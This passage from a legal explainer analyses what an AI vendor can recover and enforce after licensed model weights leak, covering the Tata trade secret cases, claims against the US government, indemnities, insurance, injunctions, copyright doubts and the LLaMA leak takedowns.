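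The $140 million in compensation was for Tata's gain from using the comparison, so Epic didn't need to show that it had lost a customer. Tata Consultancy Services (2023) argued to the Supreme Court that Epic had suffered no harm and that Tata hadn't benefited, but the court declined to hear the case. The two companies then argued over about $6 million in interest until June 2025, more than ten years after Epic sued.

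### Computer Sciences v. Tata

The second case also involved Tata. Computer Sciences Corporation (CSC) licensed the insurance software Vantage and CyberLife to the insurer Transamerica. In 2014, CSC agreed that Transamerica's contractors, including Tata, could use and modify the software "solely for the benefit" of Transamerica.

Tata maintained the software while building a competing product, BaNCS. Tata won a $2.6 billion contract to move the insurer Transamerica to BaNCS, and in 2018 it hired more than 2,200 Transamerica employees. In February 2018, CSC wrote to Transamerica asking it to confirm that CSC's secrets were safe, and from June it also wrote to Tata. Transamerica replied that it had seen no sign of misuse.

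CSC found the evidence in March 2019, when someone mistakenly copied one of its employees, who had a Transamerica email address, on a Tata email chain. The chain contained parts of the Vantage source code and showed that the BaNCS team was trying to work out how Vantage did one of its calculations. CSC sued that August.

| Stage | Epic: compensation and punitive damages | CSC: compensation and punitive damages |
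|---|---|---|
| Jury | $240 million and $700 million | $70 million and $140 million (advisory) |
| Trial judge | $140 million and $280 million | $56 million and $112 million |
| After the appeals | $140 million and $140 million | $56 million and $112 million |

CSC had no contract with Tata. Tata argued that its agreements with Transamerica allowed what it did, but Higginson rejected that reading and also relied on CSC's letters as evidence that Tata knew of the objections. A model vendor that suspects a contractor should therefore write to the contractor as well as the customer, because a letter makes it much harder for the contractor to claim later that it didn't know.

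CSC's expert calculated Tata's gain both as the $56.2 million in development costs it had avoided and as the $55.5 million in profit it had expected to make. The judge awarded the larger amount. The two amounts are unusually close. For a model they could be far apart, since a thief might avoid a $60 million training run and still attract few customers.

US appeals courts disagree about when a vendor can recover these avoided costs. In *Syntel v. TriZetto* (2023), the Second Circuit threw out a $285 million award because an injunction had stopped the misuse and the secrets had kept their value. In another case, Judge Higginson of the Fifth Circuit held that the vendor doesn't need to show a separate loss of its own, but that the same gain can't justify both damages and an injunction. His court therefore kept the award in that case and narrowed the injunction.

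Tata Consultancy Services (2026) asked the Supreme Court to resolve the circuit split over avoided-cost damages and to consider whether punitive damages can exceed compensatory damages that are already large. The court declined to hear the appeal on June 15 (Reuters, *US Supreme Court rejects Tata challenge to $168 million award*, 2026), which left the split unresolved (Faegre Drinker, *Supreme Court Allows Circuit Split to Persist, Leaving Intact Avoided-Cost Damages Theory*, 2026).

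The disagreement may matter less after a public leak. The New York court suggested that awarding avoided costs can be appropriate when the misuse has damaged or destroyed the secret's value, and publishing the weights would do that. The disagreement matters more if a rival has used the model privately and a court has already ordered the rival to stop.

DXC Technology, CSC's successor, announced on June 23 that it had collected the award for the misuse, plus interest, from Tata (*DXC Collects $213,560,494.98 in Landmark IP Theft Case From TCS*, 2026). Transamerica had told Tata in 2019 that it would indemnify Tata only if Tata had complied with their contracts. The trial judge later found that Tata had misled Transamerica, so Tata would have had trouble relying on that promise.

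These cases are encouraging for a vendor whose customer hires a large contractor, but they're a poor guide to most leaks. Tata had the money to pay, and it used the material to build its own business, which gave the courts a gain to measure. A contractor's employee who posts a model online to impress people would have neither the money nor a measurable gain. Both vendors' secrets also stayed out of public view, unlike a model posted online.

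### When the customer is the US government

Under a rule called sovereign immunity, nobody can sue the US government without its consent, but the government has consented to claims for breach of contract. The vendor must first file a claim with the official who manages the contract, and can then go to a board of contract appeals or the Court of Federal Claims. It can't get punitive damages there. If the vendor sold through a reseller, the agency may argue that its only contract is with the reseller.

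A trade secret claim against the federal government is harder because the Defend Trade Secrets Act doesn't prohibit lawful government activity or waive the government's immunity. The Federal Tort Claims Act allows some claims over wrongdoing by federal employees, but it excludes punitive damages and claims about policy decisions.

A vendor could also argue that the government has taken its property. In 1984 the Supreme Court held in *Ruckelshaus v. Monsanto* that trade secrets can be property and that the government may have to pay for disclosing them. The argument is much stronger when an agency decides to publish a trade secret than when a clerk steals it, because a taking normally requires an authorized act.

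*Bitmanagement v. United States* shows how little a vendor can recover even when it wins. Bitmanagement, a small German company, made software for viewing 3D models. The US Navy bought a limited number of licenses through a reseller and then installed the program on more than 400,000 computers. The company sued for copyright infringement in 2016 and at first asked for almost $600 million.

The Navy argued that Bitmanagement had agreed to the installations. In 2021 an appeals court found that the company had consented only on the condition that the Navy track how many people used the program at once, which the Navy had failed to do. That made the Navy liable, but Bitmanagement still had to show what the copies were worth.

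By then Bitmanagement was asking for about $86 million. The Court of Federal Claims instead estimated the price the two sides would have agreed on, based mostly on how many people had used the program. It awarded $154,400, less than 40 cents per copy. The appeals court upheld that amount in January 2025.

An agency that makes 50 unauthorized copies of a model and uses two of them might likewise owe very little, although each unused copy is another that somebody could steal. A vendor can reduce this problem by setting a price in the contract for every extra copy, used or not. The vendor can't count on a copyright claim like Bitmanagement's, because nobody knows whether copyright protects model weights.

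If the weights leaked from the agency, the vendor would have a better argument that it lost more than a license fee. It would need a contract that clearly made the agency responsible for custody and proof that the leak came from the agency. On a classified network, much of the evidence could be secret.

### When a leaked model harms outsiders

Suppose criminals use a bank's leaked copy of a model to attack a hospital, and a patient is injured. The patient can sue the criminals if anyone finds them. The patient might also sue the bank or the vendor for negligence, but would have to show that the defendant owed strangers a duty of care and that the criminals' actions didn't break the causal link between the leak and the injury. No court is known to have decided such a case about leaked weights.

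The patient probably can't enforce the license itself. Mistral AI's partner terms exclude third-party beneficiaries, so outsiders get no contractual rights from them. This exclusion doesn't prevent a negligence claim.

Where French law governs those terms, it may also help the patient. Since 2006, France's highest civil court has allowed outsiders to sue when a breach of someone else's contract harms them. In 2024 it held that the contract's limits on liability can apply to such a claim. That ruling would be of little help to a Mistral customer whose liability is uncapped.

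If the patient sues the vendor, the vendor will turn to the bank's indemnity, and much will depend on its wording. Cohere requires the client to cover outsiders' claims related to any breach of the license, as well as claims over use of the products that results in "death, injury, or damage". The wording on use doesn't specify that the client must be the user, so it could cover a thief's attack.

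Mistral's indemnity is narrower. It covers claims related to "the use of the Mistral AI Products in violation of these Terms". The bank could argue that it only lost the model, and that the criminals who used it never accepted the terms. Mistral would reply that the clause doesn't say whose use counts. A vendor could avoid this argument by mentioning leaks explicitly in the indemnity.

Suppose the patient wins $30 million from the vendor. Under Cohere's terms, the customer would probably have to reimburse the vendor for all of it, since the indemnity has no cap. Under Mistral's direct terms, unless the cap has an exception for the indemnity, a customer that pays $2 million a year might owe at most $2 million even if the indemnity applied, and Mistral would bear the other $28 million. A customer that has to pay can try to recover the money from a contractor that caused the leak, but the contractor's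 liability may be capped too.

### What insurance covers in 2026

A customer's cyber insurance would probably help cover the costs of a leak but not the value of the model. These policies typically pay for investigators, lawyers and notices to people whose data an intruder took. Many also cover claims that the customer failed to protect another company's confidential information, which could include a vendor's weights.

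Exclusions vary between insurers and matter more than a policy's headline limit. Policies often exclude the value of trade secrets, and some exclude liability that the customer has only because it agreed to it in a contract. If a bank agreed to pay $50 million for any leak, its insurer might therefore cover only what a court would have made the bank pay without that promise. Insurers also generally refuse to cover deliberate wrongdoing by senior managers.

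General liability insurance, which covers injuries and property damage, has become less dependable for AI. Verisk, which writes standard policy forms for US insurers, released exclusions for generative AI that insurers could use from January 2026. A policy with the broadest exclusion might not pay for the patient's injury in the example above. The exclusions are optional, so the customer has to check its own policy.

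The vendor's insurance has a similar gap, because an ordinary cyber policy usually doesn't pay for the lost value of the policyholder's own secrets. Some insurers sell special cover for intellectual property, but the vendor would first have to agree with the insurer on what the weights are worth and how customers guard them.

A vendor could require customers to carry insurance that expressly covers the loss of another company's trade secrets, and ask to see the policy before delivering the weights. The published terms of Mistral and Cohere don't require this. In the $100 million example, a $20 million policy would let a smaller customer pay ten times its annual fee, but the vendor could recover that much only if the contract's liability cap was at least that high.

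## Can a court stop a leaked model from spreading?

A court can sometimes stop a leaked model from spreading while only one or two known people have it. Once thousands of strangers have downloaded it, no order will get the copies back, and the weights have probably stopped being a trade secret. The vendor may also have no copyright in the weights, which would weaken its takedown notices to websites.

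Suppose an engineer at a hospital copies a licensed model to a portable drive and sells a copy to a start-up. Somebody at the start-up posts it on a website, and thousands of people download it. The table shows what a US court could do at each stage.

| How far the leak has gone | Possible order | Against whom | Likely effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| The engineer has the only stolen copy | Seize the drive, or hand it over and make no more copies | The engineer | Ends the leak, unless there is a hidden copy |
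| The start-up has bought a copy | Stop using the model, delete it and name the seller | The start-up and the engineer | Stops a buyer that the vendor can identify |
| The file is on a public website | Remove the file and reveal who posted it | The person who posted it, and sometimes the website | Removes that copy, and may save the secret if few people downloaded it |
| Thousands of people have copies | Pay damages, and stop profiting from the theft | The engineer and the start-up | Almost none on the copies in circulation |

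### While one person has the file

The vendor would usually ask for an injunction, a court order to do something or stop doing it. A US judge can issue one without hearing from the other side, usually for up to 14 days, or one that lasts until the trial. According to Chambers' *AI & Intellectual Property 2026* (2026), a legal guide whose US chapter is by the law firm Sidley Austin, the judge considers whether the vendor is likely to win, whether it faces irreparable harm, how the order would affect each side, and the public interest. Courts don't presume irreparable harm, so the vendor has to prove it, and will have trouble claiming an emergency if it waits two months before asking.

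In *AB v CD* (2014), the English Court of Appeal held that a liability cap can be a reason to grant an injunction, because the capped damages may not make up for the loss. A vendor that could recover only $2 million of a $100 million loss from a customer would have a good argument for an order requiring the customer to secure its remaining copies.

An engineer who has already stolen the file may ignore an injunction. The Defend Trade Secrets Act, the US federal law, therefore lets a judge order an emergency seizure without warning the thief, though only in extraordinary circumstances. The vendor must show, among other things, that:

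- the engineer has the file and obtained it improperly, or conspired to;
- the engineer would hide, move or destroy it if warned;
- an ordinary order wouldn't work.

Law enforcement officers carry out the seizure, and the vendor's staff can't take part. The court keeps what the officers seize and must hold a hearing within seven days. The vendor may owe damages if the seizure was wrongful or excessive.

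In 2016 a New York federal court ordered a seizure in *Mission Capital Advisors v. Romaka*, against a former employee who had taken client lists and hadn't responded to an earlier order. A seizure could work just as well for weights on a known drive, but it would miss a second copy in an online storage account that nobody had connected to the person who took them.

### When someone else buys a copy

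The license is a contract between the vendor and the hospital, so a judge can use it to order the hospital to secure its own copies and preserve its logs. The start-up never agreed to the license, so it isn't bound by the terms, even if they forbid "any person" to use an unauthorized copy.

Henderson and Lemley's *The Mirage of Artificial Intelligence Terms of Use Restrictions* (2024) describes the same problem for models that companies publish or offer online. The developer often has no valid contract with the person it would want to sue. Henderson and Lemley also warn that US copyright law increasingly overrides contract terms that only restrict copying. A negotiated promise of secrecy is probably safer, because copyright law doesn't impose a duty of secrecy.

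Trade secret law can apply to the start-up even if it never signed a contract with the developer. A buyer is liable if it knew, or had reason to know, that someone had obtained the secret through theft, bribery, a breach of a duty of secrecy or other improper means. A start-up that pays an anonymous seller $50,000 in cryptocurrency for a model that its developer has never published would have difficulty convincing a court that it had no reason to know.

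If a consultant sold a start-up the leaked model as a fine-tuned version of a free one, the start-up wouldn't be liable for using it before it had reason to suspect a leak. A letter with the vendor's evidence, such as a watermark match, would give it that reason.

Even then, a US judge can in exceptional circumstances let the start-up keep using the model in return for a royalty, for example if it had already built its main product on it. The EU's 2016 directive on trade secrets has a similar test of knowledge, and lets courts order payment instead of a ban when the user was innocent at first. An emergency seizure would be harder to get against an honest buyer, because the vendor must show that the buyer used improper means or conspired to use them.

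The vendor would also want the start-up to delete any models it had built from the stolen one. According to Chambers, a court may be able to order a company to delete or retrain a model, but such orders are exceptional. The vendor would have a strong case if the start-up had only compressed the weights, and a harder one if the start-up had trained a new model on both the stolen model's answers and the start-up's own data.

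### When the file is on a public website

If the person who posted the file used a false name, the vendor can sue an unnamed defendant and ask the court to order the website to disclose the account's details. Those details may identify the person, or may lead only to a throwaway email address.

The website is harder to sue because Section 230 of the Communications Decency Act protects US websites from most claims over what their users post. Section 230 has an exception for intellectual property, but Congress specified that the Defend Trade Secrets Act doesn't count as an intellectual property law under that exception. So a federal trade secret claim against an ordinary host would probably fail, but Section 230 wouldn't block a copyright claim. Many hosts will still remove a stolen file when asked, particularly if the vendor shows them a court order against the person who posted it.

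Speed matters because a brief posting doesn't necessarily end the secret. The California Court of Appeal said in *DVD Copy Control Association Inc. v. Andrew Bunner* (2004) that information can remain secret if its publication is so obscure, brief or limited that the people who would value it don't generally learn of it. If the host removes the model after an hour and its records show 12 downloads, the vendor can try to find everyone who downloaded it, which wouldn't be realistic with 12,000 downloads.

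### Whether the secret survives publication

The *Bunner* case involved CSS, the system that scrambled films on DVDs. An industry association licensed it to manufacturers, gave each a different key and made them promise confidentiality. On October 6, 1999, a program called DeCSS that could unscramble the films appeared online. It contained the key of one licensee, Xing, so its author had apparently created it by reverse-engineering Xing's software.

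In November, lawyers for the film industry sent 66 letters demanding that websites remove the program or links to it, and about 25 of the sites came down. The association sued on December 27, 82 days after the first posting. By then it had counted at least 118 web pages that had displayed or linked to the program, of which about 93 still did. The lawsuit led people to spread the code further. Programmers held contests for ways to distribute it, and people handed out disks at the courthouse and printed parts of the code on T-shirts.

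A trial judge ordered the defendants to stop posting the program, partly because a thief could otherwise destroy any secret by publishing it quickly. In 2003 the California Supreme Court held that such an order didn't violate free speech, as long as trade secret law justified it. The Court of Appeal then decided that trade secret law didn't justify the order, because hundreds of websites had posted the program before the association sued and no secret was left to protect.

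Andrew Bunner, who had republished the program, had a separate defense because the association couldn't show that CSS was still secret when he posted DeCSS. The court rejected the idea that people are liable for repeating public information just because they know its origin is suspect. After a widely reported leak, that rule would make most people who had read the news liable if they repeated the information.

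The court was reviewing a temporary order on a limited record, and its decision doesn't bind courts outside California, but its reasoning applies well to leaked weights. A vendor could argue that the file is less widely "known" than a short program, since few people own the hardware to run a very large model. That argument is weak if the vendor's competitors can download the file, because the vendor most needed to keep it secret from them.

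In *Underwater Storage v. United States Rubber* (1966), the defendant had taken another company's secrets, used them to build a storage system for the US Navy and later published them. A federal appeals court held that the rest of the world might be free to copy the secrets, but that publication didn't protect the defendant. In the hospital example, the vendor could still claim damages from the engineer and from a start-up that knowingly bought the file before it became public. A judge might also temporarily stop the start-up from using the model, to take away its head start.

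EU law makes a similar distinction. Under the 2016 directive, a court must lift an order at the defendant's request if the information is no longer secret, unless the defendant is at fault for that.

Publication of leaked weights can also affect the confidentiality duties of customers who had no part in the leak. Under Section 9 of Mistral AI's partner terms, information is not confidential if it is public through no act or failure of the recipient. A customer that had protected its own copy could therefore argue that Section 9 no longer required it to keep the weights secret. Section 2.5 separately requires confidentiality for weights and has no such exception, and neither does Cohere's license. The limits on how these customers may use the model would continue in any case.

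### Reasonable measures and unused audit rights

Weights are a trade secret only if the vendor took reasonable measures to protect them. Courts decide what is reasonable based on the circumstances. Chambers lists contracts, staff rules, and technical controls such as encryption and monitoring. If the vendor sued a start-up, the start-up would ask for the vendor's other licenses and security records and look for the weakest.

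A vendor probably doesn't lose its protection because its contracts merely require confidentiality, at least when it also has good technical controls. It would be more likely to lose protection if it had sent readable weights to 200 customers without asking how any of them would store the file. The start-up's lawyers might find Cohere's public download instructions more useful than its confidentiality clause, because the instructions leave the license ID poorly protected.

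One careless licensee doesn't prove that a licensor's secrecy measures were unreasonable. The trial judge in *Bunner* found that the DVD association had made reasonable efforts to protect its secret for nearly three years, even though the leak apparently came through Xing, a licensee. The Court of Appeal reversed the judge's order on other grounds.

An unused audit right probably wouldn't end the protection by itself either. The law requires reasonable measures, and many companies share secrets without any right to inspect. Inaction after a warning would look much worse. If a hospital's download record showed three unexplained copies and the vendor did nothing for a year, the start-up could argue that the vendor had stopped caring about secrecy.

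A company can lose protection for its information by failing to follow the contract's own confidentiality procedure. In *Convolve v. Compaq* (2013), a company disclosed technical information under an agreement that required it to confirm in writing that the information was confidential. It didn't, and a federal appeals court held that the information had lost its protection. Mistral's terms reduce this risk by also covering unmarked information that the customer should reasonably have recognized as confidential. Labeling the weights is still worthwhile because it takes little effort.

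### The doubt over copyright in weights

Copyright would be more useful than trade secret law after a leak. It doesn't end when a work becomes public, and a person who copies the work can infringe without knowing it was stolen. But it's doubtful that weights qualify for copyright.

US copyright requires a human author. In *Thaler v. Perlmutter*, a federal appeals court applied this rule to a picture that a computer scientist said his AI system had made by itself. The Supreme Court declined to review the decision in 2026, according to the law firm Bilzin Sumberg. Henderson and Lemley argue that the rule probably excludes model weights too, because engineers choose the data and the training method but an automated process sets the billions of numbers. Copyright also doesn't cover purely functional things, such as a method of operation, and weights exist to make a model work.

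To argue that copyright covers its weights, a vendor could point to the many decisions its engineers made, because the appeals court in *Thaler* did not exclude works that people make with the help of AI. The vendor could also compare weights to object code, the ones and zeros that a computer runs, which copyright covers even though people can't read it. The comparison is imperfect, because a computer normally produces object code from source code that a programmer wrote, while nobody writes an earlier version of the weights.

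No US court had squarely recognized copyright in model weights by mid-2026, according to Chambers. *Current Model Cards Are Insufficient for Downstream Governance of Open-Weight Foundation Models* (2026) also finds no settled precedent and describes copyright protection as unlikely. US patent law doesn't cover a bare set of numbers, so the weights alone can't be patented.

The law in Europe is also unsettled. Wolters Kluwer's *Are AI models' weights protected databases?* cites a ruling by the EU's Court of Justice that expression dictated by its technical function isn't original enough for copyright. The post suggests that the EU's separate database right might apply instead. That right lasts 15 years and protects a substantial investment in obtaining, checking or presenting a database's contents.

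The main obstacle is that money spent on creating data doesn't count toward the right, and training seems to create the weights. The post argues that training organizes information that was already in the data, but no court is known to have accepted this argument for weights. The right is also limited to people and companies based in the EU. Mistral could try to use it, but OpenAI and Cohere probably couldn't unless a European subsidiary had made the investment. A vendor might have a better copyright claim in the UK, where the law can treat a computer-generated work as having an author, though that claim is equally untested.

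Whether the vendor owns a copyright in its weights is a separate question from whether the weights contain copies of books or songs from the training data. The US Copyright Office thinks they can, although *Probabilistic "Copies" in Generative AI Models* (2026) points out that the Office cited no case for its view. If the Office is right, the copyright holders of those books and songs might have claims over a leaked model, but the vendor would gain no rights of its own.

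### Takedown notices and the LLaMA leak

Under the US Digital Millennium Copyright Act (DMCA), a copyright owner can send a website a notice to remove an infringing file. If the site doesn't comply, it can lose its protection from copyright claims. The person who posted the file can reply with a counter-notice. According to GitHub's *Guide to Submitting a DMCA Counter Notice*, the code-sharing site then waits 10 to 14 days and restores the material unless the owner sues. A vendor that isn't sure it owns a copyright may therefore have to choose between testing that in court and letting the file be restored.

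In 2023, someone posted a torrent of Meta's LLaMA model, a link for downloading it through a file-sharing network, on 4chan. Meta had offered the model to approved researchers under a noncommercial license. In a statement to Vice, quoted in full in *Facebook's Powerful Large Language Model Leaks Online*, Meta didn't deny the leak and defended its policy of sharing models with researchers.

On March 20, a company acting for Meta sent GitHub a notice about a collection of files called llama-dl (Meta, 2023). The company described Meta as the owner of the copyright "and/or" other exclusive rights, but did not explain which parts of LLaMA it thought copyright covered. GitHub applied the notice to the original collection and all its copies, 403 in total.

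According to Plagiarism Today's *3 Count*, the user who had posted llama-dl filed a counter-notice arguing that copyright didn't cover the material. GitHub soon restored it, and Meta doesn't seem to have taken further legal action, so no judge decided whether Meta owned a copyright in the weights. CyberScoop reported that several torrents already offered the model, and Meta's takedown notice did nothing to remove them. In June, two US senators complained that the model was available to anyone in the world (Office of Senator Josh Hawley's *Hawley and Blumenthal Demand Answers from Meta* (2023)).

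A vendor has a better claim if the thief also posts the vendor's software. Copyright covers program code if people wrote enough of it, and a package like Cohere's includes some code. But a thief can delete the code and post only the weights, which users can run with free software.

Takedowns have limits even for code. *The Claude Code leak that spurred 8,100 DMCA takedown notices* (Jenkins, 2026) describes how Anthropic accidentally released 512,000 lines of source code for Claude Code, its programming tool, in spring 2026. The release contained no model weights. Copies spread across GitHub within hours, according to Heise's *Claude Code Leak*. GitHub first applied Anthropic's takedown notice to about 8,100 repositories, and Anthropic then cut its request to one repository and 96 copies, according to APH Networks' *Anthropic Issues Copyright Takedowns to Scrub Claude Code Leak*.

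EU takedown notices depend less on copyright. Under the Digital Services Act, hosts must let people report any illegal content, which probably includes a stolen trade secret. A host that knows the content is illegal and doesn't act quickly can lose its protection from liability. A vendor might therefore get a faster result with a European notice based on trade secret law, if it acts while the model still counts as a trade secret.

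### Foreign courts and file-sharing networks

The Defend Trade Secrets Act can apply to conduct abroad if the offender is American or if an act that furthered the offense took place in the US. A theft from a hospital in Boston would probably be enough, even if the buyer ran the model in Romania. In 2024 a US appeals court applied the law to worldwide sales by the Chinese radio maker Hytera, which had used American trade shows to market products based on secrets stolen from Motorola.

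Getting a foreign company to obey is harder. The US isn't party to a broad treaty on enforcing judgments, Chambers notes, and many countries don't enforce foreign injunctions. The vendor would usually have to file a new case in the country where the buyer or the server is. A host that hides its owner's identity can move the file to another country before that case begins.

The license determines where the vendor can sue its own customer. Cohere's license requires lawsuits to be filed in Toronto but lets Cohere seek an injunction over confidentiality in any appropriate place. Mistral's partner terms require all disputes to be heard in Paris, or in Santa Clara County, California, for US customers, with no exception for emergencies. EU rules would still let a German court issue a temporary order against a German customer while the main case continues in Paris. A customer in Singapore might be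 able to use the clause to delay an urgent order there.

File-sharing networks are worse for the vendor because they have no central copy. On BitTorrent, people who download a file also send pieces of it to others, so the model remains available as long as enough of them stay connected. A court can order a website to remove its link, but the link is a short line of text that anyone can post again. Courts in some countries can make internet providers block websites, though they mostly do so for copyright owners.

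A leaked model can also spread much faster than a court can act. A home connection of 100 megabits per second can download the 50-gigabyte compressed model in just over an hour. If someone posts the link on Friday evening, thousands of people could have the model before a judge reads the vendor's request on Monday.

### What the vendor can do without a court

The vendor first has to decide whether to confirm the leak. If it does so publicly, people will learn that the file is genuine and worth downloading, but companies will also have reason to know that the model is stolen, which makes it harder for them to use it openly. A private letter to the most likely buyers and hosts has much of the same legal effect with less publicity, so it makes sense while few people know about the leak.

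Retiring the model is another option. A leaked copy keeps running, but it loses commercial value as better models appear, and a vendor with a successor almost ready may lose fairly little by retiring the old one. Paying customers need time to switch, and the license may entitle them to notice, as Mistral's partner terms do. The vendor should also test its newer models against attacks developed with the leaked weights, because prompts that defeat one model's safeguards sometimes work on another.

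The vendor can also tolerate the leak or publish the model itself. Mistral tolerated the miqu leak. Meta released Llama 2 publicly in July 2023, a few months after the LLaMA leak, and later told the US Copyright Office that it had also released Llama 3 under its own "open-source style license" (Meta, 2024). The leak may have had little influence on those decisions, since Meta already favored sharing its models.

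Publishing the model gives businesses a legitimate source and may earn the vendor some credit and goodwill. It's a poor choice if the vendor had kept the model closed because it was dangerous, since many people who would never look for a torrent would download an official copy. Publishing also ends any remaining secrecy, so other customers would have little reason to guard their copies. The vendor could attach conditions to the release, such as a ban on harmful uses, but Henderson and Lemley doubt that courts would enforce many of them.
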